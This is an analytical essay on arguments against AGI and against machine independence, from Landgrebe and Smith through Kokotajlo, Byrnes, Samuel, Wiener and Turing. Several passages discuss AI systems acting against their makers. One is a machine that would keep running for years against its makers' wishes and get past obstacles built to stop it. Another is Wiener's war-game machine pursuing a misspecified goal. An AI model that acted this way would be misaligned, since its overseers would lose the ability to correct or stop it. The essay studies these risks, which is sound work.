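Landgrebe and Smith point out that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and argue that modern physics does not support it. They also stress that the simulation needs *H* and the starting state. For a brain, this means describing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings, which constantly exchange energy and information with the brain. Nobody has such a description or any way to measure the starting state.

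This is a good answer to anyone who proposes to copy a brain particle by particle, but it also changes the authors' claim. They write that nobody can obtain the equations and measurements for a complex system, but that they do not consider its dynamics uncomputable once known. On this account, a computer could run a mind if someone supplied the right program, but finding that program is impossible.

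Their remaining reply is that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one path of a non-ergodic system, and could not predict an open environment. But the person whose brain was simulated could not predict that environment either. An exact simulation of a competent adult, connected to suitable senses and limbs, would presumably cope with surprises as well as the adult does, which would make it an AGI by their definition.

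### Impossible, or beyond present methods?

Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, thinks the book conflates two claims. The first, which he calls the Epistemic Cannot, is that no currently known mathematical method can model complex systems. The second, the Logical Cannot, is that no such method could ever exist. He argues that the book asserts the second but gives evidence only for the first.

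The book is open to this criticism because it compares its thesis with the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. He showed that if such a program existed, it could be used to build another that stops exactly when the first predicts it won't, which is a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossibility in this mathematical sense, but, as Rapaport observes, they offer no such proof. Instead they survey existing methods and find that each one fails. Their wording, such as "any known type of mathematical model", often leaves open the possibility that other methods could succeed.

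Landgrebe and Smith give reasons for expecting no new method. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." The book cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such an advance. Rapaport replies that this is an appeal to authority, and that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. Landgrebe and Smith also trace the limit to human biology, on the grounds that our mathematics can describe only regularities. That argument is more interesting, but it is an unproven hypothesis about what human minds can invent.

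Saba admired the book and found much of it very convincing, but he similarly objected that "never" is a very long time. He also questioned whether engineers need a model of what they build. Programs written in Lisp, for example, can rewrite themselves while they run. They work on ordinary computers even though no general method can predict what they will do, since that would require solving the halting problem.

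The authors would presumably answer that the Lisp program is still a logic system, because every step follows from explicit rules. If so, the term covers machines whose behaviour nobody can predict, and applying it to a machine doesn't guarantee that its makers know what it will do. The same is true of trained networks, whose behaviour nobody models in advance.

### An attempted proof about learning

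Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) tried to supply the kind of proof that Rapaport found missing. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they argued that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows too fast with the size of the problem for any realistic computer to perform.

The engineer in the thought experiment has every advantage. She can draw as many error-free samples of human behaviour as she has time to use, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves as a human might, and she has to do it in a feasible amount of time. The program only has to do better than choosing behaviours at random, by a margin that is not vanishingly small.

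Van Rooij and colleagues then showed that a method which always succeeded at this could also solve a problem that mathematicians have shown to be as hard as a large family of famously difficult ones. Almost all computer scientists believe that no efficient method can solve the problems in that family. If they are right, the engineer has no efficient method either.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. A hardness result shows that a method must fail on some distributions of situations and behaviours. To conclude that learning from people is intractable, one must also show that human behaviour is among the difficult cases, which van Rooij and colleagues did not do. Similarly, it is easy to prove that no program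 can shorten every file, but compression programs shorten English text very well because English is full of patterns.

Guerzhoy saw two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to reason about the distribution it produces. They would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a particular learning system to favour some patterns over others. A system whose biases suit human behaviour might learn it easily while failing on most other data.

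His objection succeeds against the proof as it stands. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with experience. Van Rooij and colleagues require a system to match human behaviour only slightly more often than chance, and language models trained on human text already continue it in human-like ways far more often than that. The theorem describes how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so it does not exclude success at any particular size, and van Rooij and colleagues regard current systems as decoys that only seem human-like. If so, the theorem needs a stricter standard of human-likeness than a small margin over chance.

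### How good the model has to be

Rapaport's other main objection is that a machine may not need an adequate model of a human being at all. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. On self-driving cars, for example, they write that "we need ... the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof". Human drivers are not that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents would be an improvement even if it sometimes crashed. Rapaport adds that a model has to leave things out to be useful. An animal or a machine that tried to take in everything around it would be too overwhelmed to act. He compares the book's argument to the claim that one can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

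Landgrebe and Smith deny that perfection plays any part in their argument. They say that nobody knows how to model, at any level of exactness, even a parrot that solves an unfamiliar foraging problem at the first attempt. This is a fair correction to Rapaport's summary, though it fits poorly with the remark about cars. It also leaves the fourth premise unsupported, because even if nobody can model the parrot, it may still be possible to build a machine that solves the parrot's problem in some other way.

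Simon examines this premise most closely. He finds two arguments for the claim that AGI would need adequate models of complex systems. One, which he calls the argument from coping, is that people cope with complex systems in their environment, and a machine could do so only by modelling them adequately. Simon replies that people do not cope with a hurricane or a stock market crash if coping means predicting it reliably. If coping means getting by with rough and often mistaken approximations, computers can use those too, and computer models are among the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes.

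The authors have since disowned the argument from coping and agree that it is flawed as Simon states it. But their 2026 argument about training data is similar, since it also depends on the claim that a machine cannot deal with an environment whose future it has not sampled.

In the argument from emulation, the complex system is the brain. Simon replies that copying one particular thing differs from producing another thing of the same type. Meteorologists may never predict to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but they can build models that develop and behave as hurricanes generally do. Someone who wanted to live on as a computer program might need a copy of their own brain, but the builder of an AGI needs only something with human-level intelligence, which may be very different from a copy of anyone's brain.

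One fallback is that a machine must at least be a complex system itself, because our complexity surely has something to do with our intelligence. Simon doubts that this rules much out. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules determine which squares on a grid are "alive" at each step, and patterns emerge that arguably have all seven features within their small world. Neural networks show several of the features during training, when their connection strengths keep changing and small differences can lead to different results. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such programs only mimic some of the output of a complex system. That may be true, but a machine's output includes everything it does to the world, and the people affected would have little reason to care whether the machine was complex in the strict sense.

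Simon is less convincing when he suggests that suitable approximations may always turn up if people try hard enough. He cites NASA's DART mission, which struck an asteroid, and its OSIRIS-REx mission, which brought back samples from another. But Landgrebe and Smith already accept that the motions of the solar system come close to those of a logic system, so successful space missions provide little evidence about brains.

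### What the argument leaves possible

Landgrebe and Smith concede in passing that partial models of complex systems exist and are perfectly computable, and that large language models are among them. But they think nobody can model the total behaviour of such a system, for example all the cognitive abilities of a human brain. In a footnote, they even describe language models as very effective for writing software when people review the output carefully.

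The argument does not apply to functional imitations, which do only some of what a brain does. It sets no limit on how much a partial model can do, short of everything a brain does. The authors suggest that intelligent behaviour needs the whole brain in working order, because intoxication and psychiatric illness impair people even when only part of the brain's functioning has gone wrong. But impaired people can still do a great deal. A drunk driver, for example, can still take a car where its owner does not want it to go.

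Landgrebe and Smith's point about training data also gives some support to the view that a machine could act independently of its makers. If a low training error guarantees nothing once circumstances change, then even thorough testing cannot guarantee that a machine will do what its developers want in a new situation. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the machine will not be intelligent, but their point also implies that it may act in ways its makers did not foresee, and perhaps in ways they prohibited. Rapaport similarly remarks, in parentheses, that a machine that failed to understand a pun might still "rule the world". To exclude such behavior, Landgrebe and Smith rely on a separate claim, that machines can have no will.

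Fjelland, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, accepts the book's whole case against AGI but rejects its title. He asks how much intelligence it takes to rule the world and, citing the politicians of the last decade, says he cannot rule out that idiots could do it. His serious point is that people may hand control to unintelligent machines, because skills decay when nobody practises them. He calls this the degeneration effect.

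In one of his examples, an airliner was approaching Buffalo on autopilot when it began to lose lift. The autopilot disengaged, as its designers intended, and the captain took over. He pulled the control lever towards him when he should have pushed it forward, and the crash killed all 49 people on board. In another, the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston in 1995 when its satellite navigation antenna failed. The crew trusted the equipment for about thirty hours while the ship drifted off course, and the officer on duty did not report failing to see an important buoy. The ship ran onto a sandbar.

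Neither machine disobeyed anyone. The autopilot worked as designed, and the navigation system kept supplying positions after its information had become wrong. Fjelland says his talk of computers ruling should not be taken literally, and his examples are better evidence that people depend on machines than that machines can act independently. But they do show that "there is nothing to fear" does not follow from "there will be no AGI", an inference the book makes in its subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. Fjelland thinks the authors could easily fix this by changing the title and removing the subtitle and the last page.

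## The argument that a partial imitation is enough

A functional imitation of a brain might act independently even if the sceptics are right that nobody can copy a brain and that no computer can model a whole mind. The British neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built an early example at home in the late 1940s from war-surplus components and parts of old alarm clocks.

### Walter's tortoises

Walter studied brain rhythms at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol. Holland recounts in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) that Walter saw no practical way to build a model with as many parts as a brain, which he took to have ten billion cells. Walter suspected that the variety of an animal's behaviour might depend less on how many cells it has than on how many ways they can be connected. If each of 1,000 cells may or may not send signals to each cell in the set, including itself,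 there are a million possible connections and 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. That is about 10^301,000, close to Walter's figure of 10^300,000. Even two cells, A and B, allow seven modes of activity: neither is active, only A is, only B is, both are, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other.

To test the idea, he built two robots, Elmer and Elsie, and showed them to the press in December 1949. They were called tortoises for their shape and slowness and, according to the University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises*, because they "taught us". Each had three wheels under a loosely hung shell. One motor drove the front wheel and another steered it, and a photocell on the same spindle always pointed where the wheel was heading. Boden, in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, counts two valves (vacuum tubes that amplify a signal), two relays and two motors, so that a tortoise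 had in effect only two neurons. The circuit produced four patterns of behaviour:

| Situation | Driving motor | Steering motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Half speed | Full speed | Loops across the floor, scanning the room |
| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | Heads towards the light |
| Very bright light | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away |
| Shell touching something | Alternating | Alternating | Butts, turns and recoils until clear |

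When an obstacle moved the shell, a switch fed the output of the second valve back into the first, and the pair began to oscillate instead of amplifying the photocell's signal. A tortoise therefore ignored even an attractive lamp until it had cleared the obstacle. It pushed lightweight objects aside on its way to the lamp and sometimes left them lined up against the wall, which looked like tidying, though the circuit had no mechanism for that.

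Walter had also fitted a small bulb that lit up when the steering motor ran, so that he could tell what the circuit was doing. In front of a mirror, the photocell picked up the bulb's reflection, which stopped the steering motor and put out the bulb. With no light to detect, the steering motor started again and the bulb came back on. The tortoise flickered and jigged at its reflection, and two tortoises that met face to face reacted to each other in a similar way. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* reproduces Walter's remarks from the mid-1950s, in which he said that this behaviour and one other were "quite frankly, surprising to us", though he and his colleagues ought to have predicted them.

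The surviving evidence for the dance is weak. In the one photograph of Elsie at a mirror, the robot has a candle on its back so that the camera can record its path, and Holland points out that the candle's reflection would have been much brighter than the bulb's. The path looks more like repeated collisions with the glass than a dance. But the circuit should produce the dance, and Walter had no obvious reason to pretend that he hadn't foreseen it.

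Walter also tried to make the tortoises recharge themselves. As a tortoise's battery ran down, its valves amplified less, so the bright lamp in its hutch no longer drove it away and it could go in to recharge. Holland found no record that the full cycle ever worked. Walter admitted that most tortoises, if left alone, would run out of power on the way. The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and nobody fitted a charger to the replacement hutch.

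Like the chess computer, the tortoises acted in ways their maker had not foreseen, and they show that this takes very simple machinery, not a brain. No part of the circuit was designed for dancing. The dance came from a bulb, a photocell and a mirror that Walter had not thought about together. Once he had seen it, he could explain it from a circuit diagram with two valves, but the makers of a network with billions of connections cannot explain its actions that way. The tortoises also got around obstacles and persisted, two abilities that, according to the narrower version of premise (1), require something like a brain. But the obstacles were furniture, not people trying to stop them, and the tortoises could not plan.

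### Why a brain would look complicated anyway

A sceptic can accept all this and insist that a machine that made plans would have to be vastly more complicated. The brain seems to be evidence for this, since it is the only thing known to plan well and it is extraordinarily complicated. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), argues that it is almost no evidence. He was then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and his target was the claim that transformative AI must be far off. (Transformative AI is usually taken to mean AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.)

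He argues that evolution tends to produce complicated, obscure and efficient designs even when a simple and wasteful one would serve an engineer as well. If a simple network ten times the size of a human brain were enough for transformative AI, human brains would still look exactly as they do.

An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose someone considers two hypotheses equally likely: that a capable machine must be as complicated as a brain, and that a much simpler one would do. If brains were certain to look complicated under the first and 95% likely to under the second, seeing that they look complicated should raise that person's confidence in the first from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.95), or about 51%.

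Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect complicated brains either way:

- Evolved creatures are generally hard to understand. Before the Wright brothers, people who watched buzzards glide without flapping could not explain it, because few of them realised that air moves up and down.
- A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, so a clever compact design is worth a great deal to an animal.
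- A childhood ten times longer would leave the young exposed to predators and accidents, so it pays to have instincts in place of lessons.
- Evolution tries out millions of individuals over millions of generations in any case, so elaborate refinements cost it nothing extra.
- A very capable animal with no instincts might not bother to reproduce. Much of the brain's complexity may therefore be there to direct behaviour towards reproduction and have little to do with ability.

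The last of these is a guess, but the second and third are hard to dispute. A critic could still say that a design that was simple, small and used little energy would have spread, so the brain's complexity is evidence that no such design exists. That seems right, but it matters less to engineers, who can build machines that are larger than a brain and use far more energy.

If the argument works, the brain's complexity no longer supports premises (1) and (2) of the sceptical argument, but the argument does not show that either premise is false. It is also compatible with the complexity brake, because even if the brain is as hard to understand as Allen and Greaves believed, no one would need to understand it.

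### Engines and muscles

Kokotajlo illustrates the argument with two versions of an imaginary dispute, one about flight and one about AI. In each, Shorty expects a short wait for the technology and Longs expects a long one. In the flight version, set in the late nineteenth century, Longs points out that birds flap, sense tiny eddies in the air and regrow their feathers, and that nobody knows how they soar or steer. Shorty answers that an engine's power-to-weight ratio matters most, and that once engines match the muscles of birds, people will work out the rest within a few years. In the AI version, Shorty's key variables are the size of a network and the length of its training. Kokotajlo estimated that the largest network at the time was about a thousandth of the size of a human brain.

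Kokotajlo began writing with only a hunch that power-to-weight ratio had been the main constraint on flight. Partway through the first draft, he looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for as many early engines as possible. Their power-to-weight ratios rose over time and reached the level of bird muscle at about the time of the first powered flight. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment had determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

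Nanjajjar could not find power or weight for many of the engines. For most of the steam engines he had only the weight of the whole locomotive, which understates their power-to-weight ratio by perhaps half. The line for birds is based on a single species. These gaps probably do not move the crossing point far, but the crossing is only one case. Any steadily rising quantity passes a given level at some time, and one invention is not enough to tell a law from a coincidence. Kokotajlo calls flight "weak evidence" for Shorty's forecast and says he would like to see a study of other inventions that have a counterpart in nature.

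He also explains why a surplus of the key variable might make up for a lack of understanding. If engines were a hundred times more powerful for their weight, many more designs would fly, including crude ones, so inventors would find one sooner, although a more powerful engine would not have got Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine off the ground. His example of a crude design was a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and its weight hung low for balance. He later acknowledged that the example was wrong, because hanging the weight low does not stabilise a hovering craft. The mistake does not affect his general point, but it suggests that "the rest" can be harder than it looks to someone who has identified the key variable.

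### A lobster's stomach and an evolved chip

Kokotajlo bases his argument on how brains came about. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing what a circuit does from how it does it.

Lobsters and crabs have a cluster of about thirty neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that controls the stomach muscles. Biologists have had its connectome for decades. Byrnes quotes *The Idea of the Brain*, a history of neuroscience, which says that after years of recordings and computer modelling, Eve Marder's laboratory still cannot fully explain how even some small parts of the ganglion work. The same neuron can behave very differently in different animals, and a single cell changes its composition and function over time. Byrnes says he did not check the book's references. The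 circuit's output, however, is a rhythm, and he remarks that one line of Python can produce a rhythm in a machine.

One line of code may not be enough, because the real circuit has to work several muscles in the right order and keep doing so as the animal grows and the sea temperature changes. Some of the circuit's complexity may serve that purpose. But a programmer could still write something adequate in an afternoon without the connectome.

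Adrian Thompson's 1996 experiment produced the same mismatch in electronics. Thompson used a chip on which software can connect the logic gates in different ways. He had a computer generate random arrangements, keep those that came closest to telling a low tone from a high one, vary them and repeat. The final circuit used 37 gates and no clock, which an engineer would have thought far too little for the job. According to Byrnes, not all of the circuit's transistors worked as on-off switches, and it seems to have relied on stray electromagnetic effects between components or through the power supply. It behaved differently on other chips of the same model.

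Thompson's circuit is evidence for both sides. Copying its wiring onto a second chip did not reliably copy its behaviour, as a sceptic about brain emulation would expect. Byrnes thinks that neurons are likely to have dozens of such side effects and that brains will have evolved to use some of them. He doubts that anyone will fully explain even the simplest worm's nervous system in the foreseeable future. But a device that tells two tones apart is easy to build from ordinary components, so someone who wanted one would never need to find out how Thompson's circuit worked.

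Byrnes generalises from these cases that if a circuit in the brain does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that is useful, and can write a program that does the same. He even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the complete nervous system of a worm with a hundred neurons. People know which abilities they are trying to explain in human intelligence, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool. But any detail of the worm's nervous system might be an accident, or might matter in a situation that comes up once in five generations, and a biologist would have no way to tell which.

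He is most confident about the neocortex, the large folded outer part of the brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning machine. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he places the instincts. An instinct might have helped early humans in 500 situations and harmed them in another 499. It would survive because it helped on balance, and there might be no simple description of what it does.

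This concession makes the counterargument more worrying. In the discussion below his essay, Byrnes says that developers probably don't need to understand human social instincts to build AGI, but that understanding them would help a great deal in making it safe. He also says these instincts will be harder to understand than the neocortex. Kokotajlo's guess about instincts and reproduction is consistent with this. If both are right, a partial imitation could learn and plan but would lack whatever makes most people reluctant to hurt each other. Nobody has shown that the brain divides this neatly, and Byrnes himself calls his optimism about understanding the neocortex a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" that many neuroscientists do not share.

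### Objections from fusion, evolution and complicated functions

A skeptic of the flight analogy can point to nuclear fusion instead. Stars are the only natural example of sustained fusion. A Shorty of the 1950s could have said that the key variables were temperature, pressure and control of the hot gas, and that better magnets would solve any problem with control. Physicists have made great progress on all three, but fusion still does not supply anyone's electricity.

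Fusion is a good objection to Shorty's forecast because it shows that people can know the key variables and improve them for decades while "the rest" takes longer than almost anyone expected. The objection is much weaker against the claim about complexity. Physicists understand quite well how stars work, and stars are not products of natural selection, so fusion is not a case in which nature's design was obscure and turned out to be necessary. Someone can agree that the brain's complexity tells us little about how hard AI is and still think, for other reasons, that AI is very hard.

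A different objection is that flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved once, so flight may be an easy problem. How often something evolved is some evidence of how easy it is, but poor evidence of how easy it is to build. No animal has evolved a wheel and axle, for example, yet carts are easy to make. A complex trait generally evolves only if each intermediate step helps the animal leave more offspring, and a slightly larger brain often may not. The objection also applies only to human-level intelligence. Animals that pursue goals, get around obstacles and resist capture have evolved many times, and some of them, such as octopuses, are only distantly related to the others. If independent action requires no more than that, its evolutionary record is more like that of flight.

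The most serious objection to Byrnes is that the function may be complicated as well as the mechanism. The lobster's stomach may have a simple function and a complicated mechanism, but nobody can write out the function of conversation in Python, even in a million lines. Programmers tried for decades to write down the rules of language and common sense, with poor results.

The counterargument does not require people to understand what a brain circuit does before they write a program to do it, although Byrnes expects them to. Training can produce a program for a function that nobody can describe. Beniaguev and colleagues' network learned to imitate a neuron from examples, and language models learned conversation in the same way. Training may fail to find some functions, but when it succeeds, the makers have a machine whose workings they did not write and do not understand. Thompson was in that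 position with a circuit of 37 gates, though he knew what he had selected it to do. Whether the makers of a trained network choose its goals in the same way is a question for the argument that a machine only does what it was built to do.

### What the sceptic has to show

Kokotajlo does not think that every appeal to the brain is hopeless. The version he rejects names a property of the brain, X, that seems important to how it works, observes that nobody knows how to give it to a machine, and concludes that transformative AI is not near. A sound version would have to establish two things:

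1. X is necessary for the ability in question.
2. Developers will not soon find a way to get X, even with much larger networks and much longer training.

Aeroplanes show how either can fail. They fly without flapping, perching, taking off from branches or matching birds' energy efficiency, so none of those properties was necessary. Control in the air was necessary, but inventors worked out how to achieve it soon after they had the engines. Kokotajlo expects developers to solve many such problems by automated search, by scaling up the other variables and by borrowing ideas from biology.

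The repaired argument is deliberately much harder to make than the original. Many familiar candidates for X fail the first test. Disrupting a brain's spikes, its glial cells (which support and surround neurons) or any of its dozens of neurotransmitters would impair a person, but this only shows that brains need them. Byrnes, who says he is speculating, expects that removing the glial cells would ruin many of the brain's computations, but that evolution would have produced equivalent circuits without glial cells if they had never existed.

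The conclusion also depends on the ability in question. Kokotajlo was writing about transformative AI, but a sceptic about independence needs an X that is necessary for independent action, which may be a lower standard than transformative AI. The repaired argument, like Allen and Greaves's, would also show only that such a machine won't be built soon, not that one will never be built.

### Learning from little data

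Kokotajlo's own choice for the best X was data-efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. People are much better at this than artificial networks. He drew on the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra to argue that it is necessary. There is plenty of data on driving trucks or answering calls, but not on running a company or leading an army. A slow learner would make many serious mistakes in such a job, and by the time it had enough experience, the world would have changed. The second premise was supported by the fact that researchers had tried for decades without success. Larger networks do learn from less data, but the improvement with size seemed too small to reach human levels.

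He called this a good argument but did not accept it. He had not checked its claims, and he suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aeroplanes would need to be as energy-efficient as birds.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), makes a stronger case that the gap is real. At about 2,000 words an hour, a person hears and reads some 200 million words by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even ten trillion is 50,000 times as many. Patel also doubts that larger networks can close the gap, and the mathematics supports him. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the errors of language models:

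error = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of connection strengths, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. The computing that training requires is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. For a fixed amount of computing, the error is lowest when the term for size is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the term for data. Now let the network become infinitely large. The size term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times what it was before the error is back where it started. That happens when *D* has shrunk by a factor of

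1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

An infinitely large network of this kind would therefore need about an eighth of the data, whereas people learn from far less than a thousandth of it. Developers often train smaller networks on more data than the formula recommends, because small networks are cheaper to run, and these networks would gain more from being larger. If the size term were three times the data term, the data needed would fall by a factor of about 140, which is still far too little to match people. However, the formula describes one way of training networks and doesn't apply to better ones.

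One reply is that the comparison is unfair, because a person comes to a new task with a lifetime of experience and a network starts from nothing. In a 2018 experiment, Rachit Dubey and colleagues used a simple video game to test how much people rely on what they already know. Players finished the original game in less than two minutes, but took more than twenty after the researchers disguised the ladders, keys, spikes and monsters beyond recognition. A trained network can also draw on what it has learned. A good language model will often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing a single example.

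Patel anticipates part of this reply. He argues that evolution cannot have pre-trained the brain the way developers pre-train a model, because the genome is too small to hold the connection strengths, just as it is too small to hold a wiring diagram. He also argues that the richness of human senses cannot explain the gap, since people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. Finally, a model that has finished its general training still needs huge numbers of expert examples to become good at a new profession, whereas an educated adult does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This last point is the hardest to answer because both learners already have a great deal of experience.

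Better methods have narrowed the gap in some places. Within a year of Kokotajlo's essay, EfficientZero had learned to play a set of Atari games better than a human benchmark, on average, after the equivalent of two hours of play on each. The program builds a model of the game and uses it to look ahead. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap described in 2025, learned a model of the game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recordings and then practised inside that model. It obtained diamonds, which takes thousands of steps, without playing the real game during training. These programs need less data because they do more computing on each example. But games are far simpler than companies or armies, and successors of EfficientZero still do badly at games where rewards are rare. A person also needs much less than 2,500 hours to learn to find diamonds.

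The second premise of the repaired argument has therefore held up fairly well for general learning since 2021, but the first has not. Patel observes that a person who had to read every public program on the website GitHub to become a competent programmer would be unemployable, while a model that learns this way can be very profitable because its developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of uses. He still expects slow learning to matter in jobs that keep presenting unfamiliar problems, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

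Data-efficiency seems even less necessary for independent action, since a machine can overstep its instructions using skills that took an enormous amount of data to acquire. The sceptic's argument is stronger when applied to self-sustaining operation. A machine that had to keep running for years against its makers' wishes would meet obstacles that its training data didn't cover, including some that people designed to stop it, and it might get only one or two chances to learn from each. Whether it could compensate by running many copies and pooling what they learned is an open question.

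## The argument that a machine only does what it was built to do

A machine that learns and plans well might still have no independence if everything it does comes from the people who built it. This view dates back at least to 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In the last of these notes, reprinted in the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

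Libarynth's *the analytical engine* gives more of the passage. Lovelace thought the engine could follow an analysis but could not anticipate any truth. She did expect it to influence science indirectly, because putting a subject into a form the engine could handle would show that subject in a new light. She therefore expected people to get new ideas from using the engine.

### Samuel's argument from instructions

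Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, made a more general argument of this kind in 1960. *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), a Fortune article by Gilbert Burck, describes how Samuel had taught a computer to play checkers (draughts). The program looked ahead at possible moves and replies. A full search would have covered about 10^40 choices, so Samuel gave the program rules of thumb and two routines for learning from experience. One stored past positions with their outcomes, and the other improved how the program evaluated positions, and before long the program beat him consistently.

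In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener cited checkers programs as evidence that machines can escape their makers' control. Arthur Samuel replied in the same journal four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes his main argument, that a machine has no will and, unless it malfunctions, produces only what people put into it. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. For example, a checkers program might come to favour positions with many kings, but only because someone told it to win and how to learn which positions lead to winning. Samuel thought that anyone who denied this must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

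Burck reports that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon considered people no more and no less determinate than computers, since genes program people at birth and experience programs them afterwards. Someone who agrees can accept that a machine's behaviour follows entirely from what people put into it and still deny that this rules out independence, because a child's behaviour similarly follows from genes and experience.

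Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules, change how they made those modifications, and design more powerful machines. But he thought someone would first have to show them how, which would take more understanding than the machines had, so people would stay ahead of them. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought it highly unlikely, because not enough was known about the brain's interconnections to build a reasonable copy. He considered it about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. This is an early form of the sceptical argument from the brain's wiring. Burck estimates that a copy would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents per cell and 1 cent per connection. But his own figures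 of 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections each give a total of about $10 billion. The cost would reach $1 quintillion only if every cell connected to every other.

Samuel's main conclusion did not depend on the brain's complexity. In comments drafted on an earlier and calmer paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) noted that new chips had greatly narrowed the gap between computers and brains. He still endorsed Wiener's earlier view that the danger of machines lay in people's own stupidities and shortcomings, not in an independent will. Since his conclusion stayed the same as the gap shrank, it must have rested on the claim about instructions.

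### Wiener on speed and purpose

Wiener worried that people might understand their machines too late to prevent a disaster. He had not claimed that machines have wills, and he allowed that people may be able, in principle, to understand any machine they make sooner or later. But to prevent a disaster, they have to notice what a machine is doing, see where it will lead and intervene before it has finished. Machines work much faster than people, and a programmer who lets a machine learn loses track of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions.

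People can lose control of a machine even if the off switch works. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which patients with sound muscles fall over because their nerves do not signal where their limbs are. He also imagined an automated bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before finding out that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener cited the checkers programs as evidence that learning had already loosened people's control. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them, using tactics that nobody had foreseen. They could consider only a fixed list of factors, but they learned how much weight to give each one. Samuel attributed his program's success to its perfect memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. This explains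 well how a machine without a will can beat its maker, but it also supports Wiener's point about speed.

Wiener also worried about the purposes people give machines. Developers could not use real nuclear wars to train a machine to fight one, so they would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival to win on points. He concluded that people who start a machine they cannot stop in time should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

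Samuel's reply does not deal with cases like these. The factory has only the intention its owner gave it, and it still ruins him. The reply works better against Wiener's comparison with slavery. Wiener argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, since many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their Roman masters. But those slaves had wishes of their own before they were enslaved, and the dispute is about whether a machine could have any.

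### Turing on teaching a machine

Turing (1950) had answered Lovelace ten years before this exchange. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing the Analytical Engine on the evidence she had, and had not ruled out a machine that could think for itself. Turing added that the engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked any other digital machine. If any such machine can think for itself, the engine could have too.

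Turing thought that people who say a machine can never surprise anyone are assuming that whoever knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated too hastily what they would do. He also wrote a program, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took any sixteen-digit number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

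Samuel could have accepted all of this, since a surprise is only an unforeseen action. Turing's account of learning is harder for him to accept. Turing guessed that a program able to pass for a person in a typed conversation might need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might just finish it:

60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 billion

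He suggested it would be quicker to write a much simpler program, something like a child's mind, and teach it, partly with rewards and punishments. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment would make it less likely.

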